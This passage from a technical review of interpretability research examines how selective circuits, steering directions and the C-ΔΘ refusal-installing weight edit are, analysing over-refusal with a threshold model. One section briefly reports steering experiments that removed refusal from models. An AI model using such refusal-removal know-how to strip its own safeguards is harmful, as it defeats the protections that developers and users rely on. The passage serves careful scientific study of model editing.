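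Addition was the exception. Removing the heads and MLP blocks exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so a circuit made of such large units can be fairly selective. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the whole addition circuit was also selective in most models.

Size also affects the neuron results, because the specificity gap compares circuits of very different sizes. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the harder science questions had about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits averaged about 2,600. Ablating the smaller circuit still damaged performance on those questions more than ablating the others did, which is strong evidence of selectivity. The circuit for the colour questions had about 6,900 neurons and the others averaged about 1,200, so some of its apparent selectivity may come from its size. Comparing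 each circuit with an equally large part of another task's circuit would separate selectivity from the effect of size.

Even the selective neuron circuits had substantial side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on the colour and science questions by 55–72% of baseline, but ablating another task's circuit still reduced it by 26–31%. The circuits for most pairs of tasks have almost no neurons in common, so shared neurons cannot explain much of this damage.

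### Feature circuits and the indirect-object exception

Li and Subramani tested whether features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B combine the consistency of blocks with the selectivity of neurons. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and about zero for heads and MLP blocks. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Feature circuits were also about ten times smaller, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

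Indirect object identification was an exception. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged, so the circuit was not necessary, and a gap near zero is weak evidence about selectivity. The same happened with features. Zeroing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing the top 10% of features, chosen separately for each example, cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000.

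Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. This is plausible, since the names change. But the top 10% for a single example is more than 1,000 features, several times as many as in the task's circuit, so some of the difference may again be due to size.

### When attribution methods disagree

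EAP-IG and RelP often selected different components for the same task, and their circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Knowing that EAP-IG had found a circuit would therefore help more in predicting its heads and blocks than knowing which task it was for.

EAP-IG raises the overlap between tasks by ranking MLP blocks so highly that they make up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. RelP selects more heads, which make up 81% of its indirect-object circuit in Gemma 2 2B. For neurons, the two methods overlap by 0.16 on the same task, while most pairs of different tasks barely overlap, which reverses the order found for heads and blocks. The task still matters, but a list of heads and blocks from one method isn't reliable evidence of which ones the model uses for that task.

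Two methods can also disagree because one is worse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with ACDC on its copying task. The overlap between their circuits was 0.60 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.28 in the largest. With the same number of edges, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the original accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's kept 79–99%, so EAP-IG had left out edges that the task needed. But repeated runs of ACDC in the largest model also disagreed about most edges, so close agreement with any other method would be unlikely.

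Some disagreement between methods would probably remain even if they were all accurate. Chen and colleagues showed that even a single method can return several good circuits with little overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tested only two tasks, but found that importance scores in GPT-2 small varied from input to input even with exact patching instead of a gradient estimate. Better approximations would therefore not remove this kind of variation.

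A larger sample of similar prompts would not remove the variation in circuits that comes from rephrasing a prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates this variation from the kind that comes from drawing a new sample. Its improved version of edge attribution patching reduces sampling variation. The paper attributes rephrasing variation to current models and to how researchers define tasks, and argues that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because nobody can test every phrasing.

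Keeping only the components that recur across methods, samples and phrasings would make a circuit more reproducible, but it could also make the circuit less selective. The heads and MLP blocks that recur most reliably within a task tend to be the ones that other tasks need too.

### Why circuits for different tasks overlap

Li and Subramani suggest that many of the shared components are general infrastructure. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Another sent 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in indirect-object sentences, so it seems to find the relevant words in very different prompts.

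The overlap could also mean that models reuse generally useful steps, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text. In that case, the circuits are sound, and researchers should not expect each task to have its own. Li and Subramani note that earlier researchers often interpreted overlap this way. Merullo and colleagues, for instance, found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit also served a task about coloured objects. But the circuits for addition and science questions overlap too, and it is hard to see what algorithm those tasks would share. Overlap is therefore weak evidence of a common algorithm unless researchers also show that the shared components do the same thing in both tasks.

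Another explanation is that the units are too coarse. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can share a block while using entirely different neurons in it. Most of the overlap disappeared when Li and Subramani divided the blocks into neurons, which directly supports this explanation. Superposition could cause the same problem among neurons, though evidently to a lesser degree.

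Random error in the attribution scores does not explain the overlap between tasks well, because it should make the circuits for different examples of a task differ, yet nearly 90% of each circuit recurred. A systematic bias toward MLP blocks could produce the overlap, and EAP-IG may well have one. Random error better explains the low reuse of neurons, but not completely if the components that select a name really do change with the name. Coarse units probably explain most of the overlap. One head finds digits in one task and names in another, which is some evidence that models also reuse useful steps.

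### Whether directions are more selective

Few people would probably edit a model by deleting whole MLP blocks. Steering changes only one direction in the activation, so it might be selective even if no head or block is. Li and Subramani acknowledge that their results apply less directly to such interventions.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of this objection. The researchers tried to make models speak like people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is fragmented, or Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but makes little sense. They either ablated a set of attention heads or steered with the average difference between transcripts of patients and of healthy speakers. On prompts not used to choose the intervention, a classifier found the intended disorder in 67 of 153 answers after steering and 1 of 139 after ablation. The ablations still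 damaged the models' language, but not in the intended way.

The steering was also fairly selective between the two disorders. On the new prompts, at least one of two experts identified Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it and in 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. At least one identified Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of 77 answers steered towards it and in 9 of 76 steered towards Broca's. The differences are about 41 and 45 percentage points, calculated in the same way as the specificity gap.

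The comparison between steering and ablation is not entirely fair. The researchers searched for a set of heads that produced the right kind of answer to one prompt, but they averaged each steering direction over dozens of transcripts or more. The ablations may have failed on new prompts because the search fitted the heads too closely to one answer.

The two directions were also very similar, with median cosines of 0.79–0.90 in every model and task. After the researchers removed the direction common to all aphasic speech, the remainders pointed away from each other. The Wernicke's remainder was enough to produce output that the classifier identified as Wernicke's aphasia in all 22 combinations of model and task. Most of each original direction therefore encoded impaired speech in general, and a smaller part determined the type.

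A fuller test of the objection has to measure side effects well beyond the target. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used 18 datasets that cover refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning and other areas. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. If $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, $P$ is the set of target datasets and $Q$ is the set of all others, their two measures are

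$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{d \in Q}(y'_d - y_d)^2} .$$

For example, if steering raises the target score from 0.6 to 0.8, it has closed half the distance to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If it changes two other scores by +0.06 and −0.08, its entanglement is about 0.07. Squaring the changes makes an accidental improvement count as a side effect just as much as an accidental harm of the same size.

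The refusal experiments removed refusal instead of adding it. The two best methods, ACE and DIM, start from the difference between average activations. Their ratios of effectiveness to entanglement ranged from 4.6 to 9.7, although removing refusal also made models more sycophantic and sometimes worse at judging moral dilemmas, by up to 26%. Across all the experiments, the largest loss on a social behaviour was 76%, while average changes in reasoning stayed below 2%. Testing only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

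The ratio is convenient, but it doesn't compare interventions at the same strength. A method called LAT had ratios of 7.05 and 8.37 for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen, about as good as the best results for refusal. Yet no method closed more than 20% of the distance to a perfect score on bias. A weak intervention with very small side effects can therefore have the same ratio as a strong one with larger side effects, and the ratio can't be used to predict what would happen if the weak one were made stronger.

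Siu and colleagues did not test adding refusal because they considered it known to make models refuse everything. The results from Sarvam-30B show that it doesn't always do so.

Conditional steering intervenes only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target prompts. In tests on removing refusal, it was as effective as steering chosen for maximum effect, with side effects close to those of a more cautious setting. It worked badly for bias, because ordinary prompts resembled the bias prompts closely enough to trigger it. Conditional steering becomes more selective by intervening on fewer prompts, but it does not separate the concepts, so side effects can still occur whenever it is active.

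Ong and colleagues steered at five strengths rather than one, all within the range where the text stayed intact, and measured how steeply each behaviour changed. Directions may be more selective than heads or MLP blocks, but these directions were not strongly selective, because they reliably affected a third to a half of other behaviours.

Ong and colleagues found that the size of a steering side effect depended mostly on which behaviour it affected, and much less on which behaviour they had steered. Ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other steering directions identified the largest side effects better than the team's own forecasting method. Anyone who steers a model repeatedly could therefore learn which behaviours change most easily and check those first.

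## What happens when the target concept is weakly represented

An edit can also lack selectivity because the model barely distinguishes the cases the edit should change from those it should leave alone. A concept is weakly represented if the model's internal states for positive and negative cases overlap heavily. Entanglement, by contrast, involves two concepts. A model might distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly and still refuse both when steered towards refusal.

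Entanglement and weak representation both show up as over-refusal, but they call for different remedies. If two concepts are entangled, a researcher can look for another direction, site or strength that changes only one of them. A weakly represented target requires first improving how well the model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer, because no intervention that relies on the same states can treat the two very differently.

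### Separation and the refusal threshold

Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Scores for harmless requests are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread but a mean of $d$. This $d$, often written d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations.

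To refuse exactly 5% of harmless requests, the threshold has to be 1.645. The share of harmful requests above it is

$$\Phi(d - 1.645),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Separation | Harmful requests refused at 5% over-refusal | Over-refusal needed to refuse 91% of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 26% |
| 1 | 26% | 64% |

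Moving the threshold only trades missed harmful requests for over-refusals, and the separation between harmful and harmless scores determines that tradeoff. Adding the same amount to every score is equivalent to lowering the threshold. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't help, because it stretches the gap between the two groups and the spread within them equally. A more elaborate rule based on the same score doesn't help either. Since a higher score always makes it more likely that a request is harmful, the best rule that allows 5% over-refusal is to refuse the requests with the highest scores, which the threshold already does.

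New training can do better by changing the scores themselves. The model's states may contain information that the refusal score doesn't use. Suppose a second signal also separates the two groups by 1 standard deviation, and its errors are independent of the first signal's. Adding the signals doubles the gap to 2 but raises the standard deviation only to $\sqrt{2}$, so the separation becomes 1.41 standard deviations. At 5% over-refusal, the model would refuse 41% of harmful requests instead of 26%. Training earlier layers could also make the model extract more information from the request.

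### Whether separation predicts steering

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions.

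*What Can We Actually Steer?* found no such relationship across 50 behaviours, but it measured something different. It used the average difference between positive and negative activations, apparently without dividing by the spread. With that division, two groups with means 10 units apart and a standard deviation of 10 have a separation of 1, while groups 3 units apart with a standard deviation of 1 have a separation of 3. The study also scored how strongly the steered replies expressed a trait, so a model that already expressed it strongly could score well even if steering did little.

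*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) avoids the second problem by defining steerability as a slope. It steers at several strengths, records the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the opposite answer, and fits a straight line to the averages. A steep slope shows that the target responds to steering, but not whether the steering is selective. Braun's result has the same limit. It also comes from a single model and from steering vectors, which cannot retrain the model to use information it had been ignoring.

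### How C-ΔΘ edits the weights

Kasliwal and colleagues (2026) designed C-ΔΘ, a weight-editing method, to make a model refuse one category of request (crime, hate, health, legal or sexual) and keep answering harmless ones. They attribute its weaker results on health and legal requests to the model's weak representation of those categories.

Their prompts come from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), which paraphrased ordinary requests to add each kind of content. "Write three adjectives that describe a day", for example, became "Write three words for plotting a heist" in the crime category. Each category has 700 training prompts and 500 test prompts. The edit has four steps:

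1. Contrast the ordinary prompts with their versions in one category, and use EAP-IG to score every MLP output channel for its effect on the first token of the reply. A channel is one of the numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream.
2. Keep the top 15–20% of channels across the model. These form the mask.
3. Fine-tune two copies of the model on the category's prompts, changing only the weights behind the masked channels. Train one copy to begin with a refusal, such as "I must politely decline", and the other to begin with something like "Sure! Allow me to".
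4. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, scale the difference, and add it to the original model.

With $\theta_0$ as the original weights, $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ as those of the refusing and complying copies, and $\alpha$ as the strength, the edited weights are

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-).$$

If a weight starts at 0.50 and training moves it to 0.53 in one copy and 0.48 in the other, the difference is 0.05. At a strength of 2, the edited weight is 0.50 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.60. Any change that both copies learn equally, such as adapting to the style of the prompts, cancels out.

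Kasliwal and colleagues say that the edit changes less than 5% of the model's parameters, which is compatible with a mask of 15–20% because most parameters were never eligible. In Llama-3.1-8B, they considered 31 MLP blocks with 4,096 output channels each, or 126,976 in total, and a 20% mask contains 25,395 of them. Each channel depends on 14,336 weights, so the mask covers about 364 million weights, or 4.5% of the model's 8 billion. A 15% mask covers about 3.4%. (Elsewhere they describe the masked weights as columns of the matrix instead of rows, which would reduce the 4.5% to 1.3%.)

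### Results by category

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in the current version of the paper. The last column estimates what moving the threshold alone would have achieved. The estimate takes the separation implied by the unedited model's refusal rates, assumes normal distributions as in the example, and lowers the threshold until over-refusal matches the edited model's.

| Category | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, after | Harmful refused, threshold moved only |
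|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2% | 83.6% | 2.6% | 55% |
| Hate | 61.8% | 83.6% | 1.0% | 59% |
| Health | 12.2% | 51.4% | 10.8% | 44% |
| Legal | 4.4% | 42.6% | 6.2% | 16% |
| Sexual | 8.4% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 28% |

The estimates are rough because the unedited model refused only 6 of 500 harmless prompts (1.2%). Even so, the edit seems to have improved the model's discrimination substantially in every category except health, where a lower threshold could account for most of the gain.

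The results for Gemma-3-4B were similar. After the edit, it refused about 91% of crime and hate prompts, with over-refusal rates of 2.8% and 1.2% respectively. For health, it refused 52.2% of the target prompts and 9.6% of the harmless ones. For legal, it refused 36.8% of the target prompts and 11.2% of the harmless ones.

Whether health and legal had smaller gains, as Kasliwal and colleagues say, depends on how one measures a gain. In Llama, harmful refusal rose by 39 points for health and 38 for legal, about as much as for crime (41) and far more than for hate (22), which had less room to rise. The gains were 72% for crime, 57% for hate, 45% for health and 40% for legal as a share of the prompts that the unedited model did not refuse. Over-refusal was also clearly worse for health and legal, so the edit was less selective for those two categories however one measures the gain.

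The models mostly kept their general abilities. Llama's scores on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) stayed within 1 point of the original 63.1, and its scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) stayed within 1.2 points of 84.4. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, was less stable. It barely changed for crime and hate but fell from 73.9 to 68.9 for health and legal and to 65.4 for sexual content. Gemma's IFEval score never fell by more than 1 point.

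### Comparison with unmasked edits

Several alternatives were much less selective. Adding a refusal vector to every prompt made Llama refuse 25.0% of harmless prompts and Gemma refuse 68.0%. Fine-tuning Llama on refusals alone made it refuse over 90% of harmless prompts in every category.

A closer comparison is the same subtraction applied to all the MLP output matrices without a mask. On crime prompts, Llama then refused 86.0% of harmful prompts and 15.4% of harmless ones, compared with 83.6% and 2.6% with the mask. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the mask, but the training also differed. The unmasked version used LoRA adapters and 25 passes over about 4,000 examples, while the masked one used 8 passes and no adapters. Crime was also the category where the mask worked best in Llama. On sexual prompts, both versions refused about 64% of harmful prompts, and over-refusal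 was lower without the mask (3.8% compared with 7.2%).

In a second unmasked version, Kasliwal and colleagues trained adapters throughout the model. They ran it on Gemma-3-4B at several strengths. Each entry gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Strength | Crime | Sexual | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.4 / 1.0 | 47.8 / 0.8 | 13.4 / 0.6 |
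| 1.0 | 83.6 / 2.2 | 83.0 / 3.6 | 47.2 / 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 96.0 / 7.8 | 99.0 / 32.2 | 89.0 / 40.2 |
| 2.0 | 99.2 / 42.0 | 100.0 / 82.0 | 99.0 / 89.2 |

These figures behave much like the threshold example. Converting each pair of refusal rates into the separation that would produce it gives values between 2.6 and 3.2 for crime across all four strengths, and between 1.1 and 1.7 for health, even though harmful refusal for health rises from 13% to 99%. Training set the separation, and increasing the strength then mostly moved the threshold.

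The sweep also undermines the claim that the unmasked edit is uniformly worse than C-ΔΘ when both refuse similar shares of harmful prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues' main comparison used strength 1.5, where over-refusal had already jumped. At strength 1.0, the unmasked edit refused 83.0% of sexual prompts and 3.6% of harmless ones, while C-ΔΘ refused 74.2% and 3.2%. On health, it did about as well as C-ΔΘ, refusing harmful prompts 5 percentage points less often but with less than half the over-refusal. Good selectivity in this model therefore did not require restricting the edit to a mask.

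### What a low refusal rate indicates

Kasliwal and colleagues attribute their results to how well the unedited models already discriminate. They count sexual content, crime and hate among the strong categories. Yet unedited Llama refused only 8.4% of sexual prompts, compared with 12.2% of health prompts. After the edit, it refused 63.8% of sexual prompts and 51.4% of health prompts. Gemma's refusal rate for sexual prompts rose even more, from 8.0% to 74.2%.

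The sexual category contradicts the explanation that an edit succeeds because its target category is well represented, if "well represented" means that the model already refuses such prompts. The explanation may still be right if the term refers to internal representation, because a model can recognize sexual content clearly and answer anyway. Researchers then have to measure the representation separately from refusal, for example with a probe trained on the unedited model and tested on new prompts. Otherwise, they would infer from the edit's success that the category is well represented, and then use that to explain the success.

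Conditional steering, which adds the refusal vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target category, provides some indirect evidence. In Llama, unconditional steering raised refusal by 24 points on harmless prompts, 44 on sexual prompts, 40 on health prompts and 44 on legal prompts. Conditional steering raised refusal by at most 1.4 points on harmless prompts, but still raised it by 41, 33 and 34 points on the other three categories, or 93%, 83% and 77% of the unconditional effect.

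This order matches how well the weight edit worked in the three categories, which gives the explanation some support. But Llama also seems able to tell health and legal prompts from harmless ones quite well, so weak representation of the topic is probably not the main reason the edit made it refuse only about half of them. Weak representation is a more plausible explanation in Gemma-3-4B, where the condition kept only 47% of the effect on health and 59% on legal, and over-refusal on the legal setting was still 15.6%.

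The categories also differ in whether a model should refuse them. The prompts that count as harmful include "Write three words on feeling unwell today" and "Write three terms defining a court verdict", both of which an ordinary assistant should answer. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* presents legal and health refusals as conditions that a developer can add to Llama's existing refusals of crime and hate. A low refusal rate for these topics may therefore mean that the model has correctly learned to answer them. Training it to refuse them has to overcome that learned behavior, which could be difficult even if the model represents the topic clearly.

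### Editing the lowest-ranked channels

To test the attribution scores, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit on the lowest-ranked channels, keeping the number of channels, strength and training data the same. Each table entry again gives harmful refusal followed by harmless refusal, in per cent.

| Category | Llama, highest-ranked | Llama, lowest-ranked | Gemma, highest-ranked | Gemma, lowest-ranked |
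|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 83.6 / 2.6 | 65.0 / 1.2 | 90.8 / 2.8 | 79.8 / 2.8 |
| Hate | 83.6 / 1.0 | 74.6 / 1.0 | 91.0 / 1.2 | 87.0 / 0.6 |
| Health | 51.4 / 10.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 | 52.2 / 9.6 | 62.6 / 26.4 |
| Legal | 42.6 / 6.2 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 36.8 / 11.2 | 27.2 / 8.2 |
| Sexual | 63.8 / 7.2 | 46.2 / 1.8 | 74.2 / 3.2 | 70.6 / 3.2 |

On average across the five categories, editing the highest-ranked channels raised harmful refusal by 39.2 points in Llama and 46.4 in Gemma. Editing the lowest-ranked channels, which EAP-IG scored as least relevant to refusal, raised it by 18.9 and 42.8 points respectively, or about 48% of the gain from the highest-ranked channels in Llama and 92% in Gemma.

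Kasliwal and colleagues conclude from the Llama results that EAP-IG finds causally relevant components. They also say that the lowest-ranked channels had a non-trivial effect only on crime and hate, but in their own figures for Llama, the largest gain from these channels was on sexual prompts, from 8.4% to 46.2%.

The comparison also gives both edits the same strength without matching their over-refusal rates. In Llama, editing the highest-ranked channels caused about four times as much over-refusal as editing the lowest-ranked ones in the legal and sexual settings, and more than thirteen times as much in health. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a stronger overall effect. If the normal model holds, strengthening the lowest-ranked edit for health until its over-refusal matched the highest-ranked edit's 10.8% would raise refusal of harmful prompts to about 62%, compared with 51.4%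 for the highest-ranked edit. That estimate depends on only 4 refusals among 500 harmless prompts, so it can't establish that the lowest-ranked channels are better.

Three pairs happen to have identical over-refusal, so they give the fairest comparison. In these pairs, the highest-ranked channels led by 9.0 points for hate in Llama, 11.0 for crime in Gemma and 3.6 for sexual content in Gemma. The ranking therefore seems to have modest value.

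Gemma's health result shows that the 92% figure can also be misleading. Editing the lowest-ranked channels there produced more refusals of harmful prompts, but also refusals of 26.4% of harmless ones. Under the normal model, weakening that edit until over-refusal fell to 9.6% would leave refusal of harmful prompts at about 36%, well below the 52.2% from the highest-ranked channels. The choice of channels may affect selectivity most in a case where the average refusal rate on harmful prompts hides the effect.

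These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the mask contains the model's refusal mechanism. Fine-tuning can make channels promote refusal even if they previously had no role in it, so this control tests where refusal can be installed rather than where the model computed it. Isolating the value of the ranking would also require random masks matched by layer, since the highest- and lowest-ranked channels may lie at different depths.

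### Overlap between the masks

Kasliwal and colleagues also compared the masks for different categories in Llama. The average overlap (shared channels as a share of those in either mask) was 0.571, with a range of 0.540–0.609. Since the masks are equal in size, about 73% of the channels in one mask are also in another. Two random masks that each contain 20% of the channels would have an expected overlap of

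$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2^2} = 0.11 .$$

They take this as evidence that refusal depends on a largely shared subnetwork and not on five separate mechanisms.

The random baseline is too low, however, because the masks are concentrated in layers 1–6 and layer 31, which contain about 23% of the eligible channels. If 80% of each mask were in these seven layers and the channels were otherwise chosen at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.41. If the masks were entirely in these layers, it would be 0.80, which is more than the observed 0.571. Without a baseline that matches each mask's number of channels in every layer, it is unclear how much of the observed overlap comes from agreement about particular channels.

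Part of the overlap could also arise because all the searches use the same ordinary prompts and score the first token of the reply, so they may all select channels that affect how replies begin. In Li and Subramani's experiments, EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped about as much, although those circuits were made of much coarser units. Comparing these five masks with one computed for a behaviour unrelated to refusal would help test this explanation.

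### Transfer between categories

Editing a model to refuse one category of request also made it refuse others. Kasliwal and colleagues tested this on SORRY-Bench, which has 10 unsafe prompts in each of 44 categories. Llama refused 5 of the 10 health prompts before editing, 8 after the health edit and 9 after the crime edit. Gemma's refusal rate on a set covering legal advice and tax evasion rose from 30% to 75% with the legal edit and to 95% with the crime edit.

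Such transfer is useful to a developer who wants a generally more cautious model, but it is a failure of selectivity if the aim is to refuse one category and answer the rest. Kasliwal and colleagues interpret it as further evidence of a shared subnetwork. The same pattern would arise if each edit lowered a common threshold for refusing anything that looked unsafe, even if the model recognized each kind of danger through separate components. The crime edit's success on legal requests also makes it less likely that Gemma represents them too weakly to refuse them, although these prompts differ from those on which the legal edit did poorly.

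Kasliwal and colleagues also merged edits for two categories into one model by averaging their weight changes, which halves any change that appears in only one mask. In Gemma, merging the sexual and health edits reduced over-refusal from about 6% to 1.6%, but harmful refusal also fell, from 88.2% to 82.2% for sexual content and from 53.0% to 39.6% for health. They say that merging tightens selectivity, but halving many of the changes also weakens the edit, which would reduce both kinds of refusal. Running the single edits at lower strengths would test this.

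### Measurement and stated limits

An automated judge produced all the refusal rates on the 500-prompt test sets. A small classifier checked each reply first, and any reply it labeled a refusal counted as one. Llama-3.1-8B then decided whether each remaining reply was an answer or a refusal. This second step could catch refusals that the classifier missed, but it could not correct answers that the classifier mistook for refusals. Replies were limited to 50 tokens, so a health or legal answer that opened with a long disclaimer might have been cut off before it became helpful. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to check the judge against human ratings.

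They also ran each edit with only one random seed. With 500 prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 4 points in either direction, not counting variation from repeating the training. They argue that the pattern was consistent across 30 combinations of model and category. This consistency supports the broad difference between crime and health, but not small differences between two edits on one model. The paper also lists two different strengths for some edits, such as 2.5 and 1.3 for crime in Gemma-3-4B, which makes those edits harder to reproduce.

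Most of the harmless test prompts were easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. A better test of selectivity would include harmless requests on the same topic, such as a question about how the police investigate a heist. Kasliwal and colleagues list refusals of borderline harmless prompts among the side effects their tests could have missed.

The paper acknowledges that edits work less well when the model represents a concept weakly or entangles it with others, and that failures tend to occur when the distinction is fine-grained or the prompts differ from the training data. It also acknowledges that EAP-IG does not give a complete causal account and that redundant pathways may remain outside the mask. The paper did not check for such pathways by ablating the masked channels in the unedited model and seeing whether it still refused.

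## Whether smaller models are harder to edit selectively

Model size may also help explain the uneven results of C-ΔΘ, which installs refusal by editing a selected part of a model's MLP weights. Kasliwal and colleagues say that larger models recover more in the health and legal categories, and that failures tend to occur when a safety distinction is "fine-grained enough to require functional structure absent at smaller scale".

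Functional structure is the degree to which distinct components or directions carry out distinct functions. The idea is presumably that a small model has fewer components, so each one serves more functions. A large model might use different parts for requests for a diagnosis and for ordinary talk about illness, while a small one uses the same parts for both. An edit to the small model would then either make it refuse both or be too weak to change much. The claim therefore predicts that edits to smaller models are less selective and also produce smaller gains. Kasliwal and colleagues inferred functional structure from refusal rates rather than measuring it.

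### What could change with size

Evidence about model size usually concerns one of these quantities, which need not change together:

- the separation of concepts in the model's internal states
- the effect of a single component on the behaviour
- selectivity at a matched operating point

The size of a component's effect on a behavior, alone or in a group, is weak evidence of how selectively that behavior can be edited. Suppose a small model refuses because five attention heads each add 2 to the logit of refusing, and a large model refuses because fifty heads each add 0.2. Each head in the large model has a tenth of the effect, but the total is 10 in both models, so editing the whole group has the same effect on refusal. The side effects depend on what else those heads do, and measuring their individual effects on refusal doesn't show that.

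Separation is more closely related to selectivity, but an edit can be much less selective than the separation allows. Two models could separate harmful from harmless requests equally well and still differ in selectivity because one edit was better tuned.

### C-ΔΘ by model size and version

In the first version of their paper, Kasliwal and colleagues argued that model size matters by comparing Gemma-2-9B with Llama-3.2-3B. The edited Gemma refused 76.0% of health prompts, and the edited Llama refused 34.4%. But the two models come from different developers, and the unedited Gemma refused 25.8% of these prompts, compared with 11.0% for the unedited Llama. The edited Gemma also refused 10.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.4% for the edited Llama.

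Comparisons within a model family are more informative. Each table entry gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

| Model | Health, first version | Health, current version | Legal, first version | Legal, current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 38.4 / 4.6 | 39.8 / 8.0 | 29.2 / 5.0 | 27.8 / 8.8 |
| Llama 3B | 34.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 8.4 | 27.8 / 4.8 | 26.0 / 8.6 |
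| Llama 8B | 35.8 / 5.0 | 51.4 / 10.8 | 28.2 / 3.4 | 42.6 / 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 47.2 / 1.0 | 52.2 / 9.6 | 24.4 / 2.8 | 36.8 / 11.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 64.8 / 9.8 | 14.2 / 0.6 | 36.4 / 5.6 | 36.2 / 11.8 |

In the first version, the Llama models' refusal of harmful prompts hardly varied with size. In the current version, the 8B model leads in both categories, which fits the claim, but the 3B model does worse than the 1B model. In the health comparison for Gemma-3, the 12B model led by 17.6 points in the first version but trails by 38 in the current one.

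Over-refusal also reverses, so the two Gemma models were at very different operating points in both versions. To compare them at the same point, we can use the threshold model again to estimate the percentage of harmful prompts each edited model would refuse at 5% over-refusal. The table shows these estimates, with the first version before the arrow and the current version after it.

| Category | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma-3 4B | Gemma-3 12B |
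|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 90 → 81 | 90 → 51 | 89 → 90 | 96 → 94 | 89 → 93 |
| Hate | 91 → 81 | 93 → 77 | 85 → 95 | 96 → 97 | 96 → 96 |
| Health | 40 → 31 | 41 → 17 | 36 → 35 | 73 → 39 | 51 → 42 |
| Legal | 29 → 19 | 28 → 18 | 35 → 38 | 33 → 22 | 34 → 21 |
| Sexual | 53 → 36 | 48 → not clear | 64 → 57 | 94 → 80 | 72 → 95 |

These estimates are rough. Some are based on only a few refusals, such as 3 in 500 harmless prompts for Gemma-3 12B on health. Changing only the strength of one edit to Gemma-3 4B moves its estimate for health from 29% to 51%, so a 20-point gap between models may not reflect a real difference.

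The Gemma-3 results differ between the two versions. In the first version, the 12B model refused more harmful health prompts only because it refused more prompts of every kind, and at equal over-refusal the 4B model would probably have refused more of the harmful ones. In the current version, the 12B edit seems to have been too weak rather than unselective, and at 5% over-refusal the two models refuse harmful health prompts at about the same rate. Neither version gives much reason to think that the 12B model is easier to edit selectively.

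The current Llama results support the claim best, since the 8B model does better than the 1B model in all five categories. But the paper also has a second set of results for the 3B model, from its experiments on merging edits for several categories. With each edit applied on its own, the model refused 81.2% of crime prompts, 88.2% of hate, 35.8% of health and 51.8% of sexual prompts, with over-refusal between 1.4% and 3.0%. These figures imply refusal rates of 92%, 93%, 45% and 65% at 5% over-refusal, which would put the 3B model slightly behind the 8B model on hate and ahead on the other three. The 3B model is therefore either the worst of the Llama models or about the best, depending on which set of its edits one counts.

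The unedited models also show little sign of an effect of size. Their refusal rates imply that the 1B, 3B and 8B Llama models separated harmful from harmless health prompts by 1.2, 1.3 and 1.1 standard deviations. For legal prompts, the separation was about 0.6 in all three. Probing might still show that the 8B model distinguishes the prompts better internally.

### What changed besides the size

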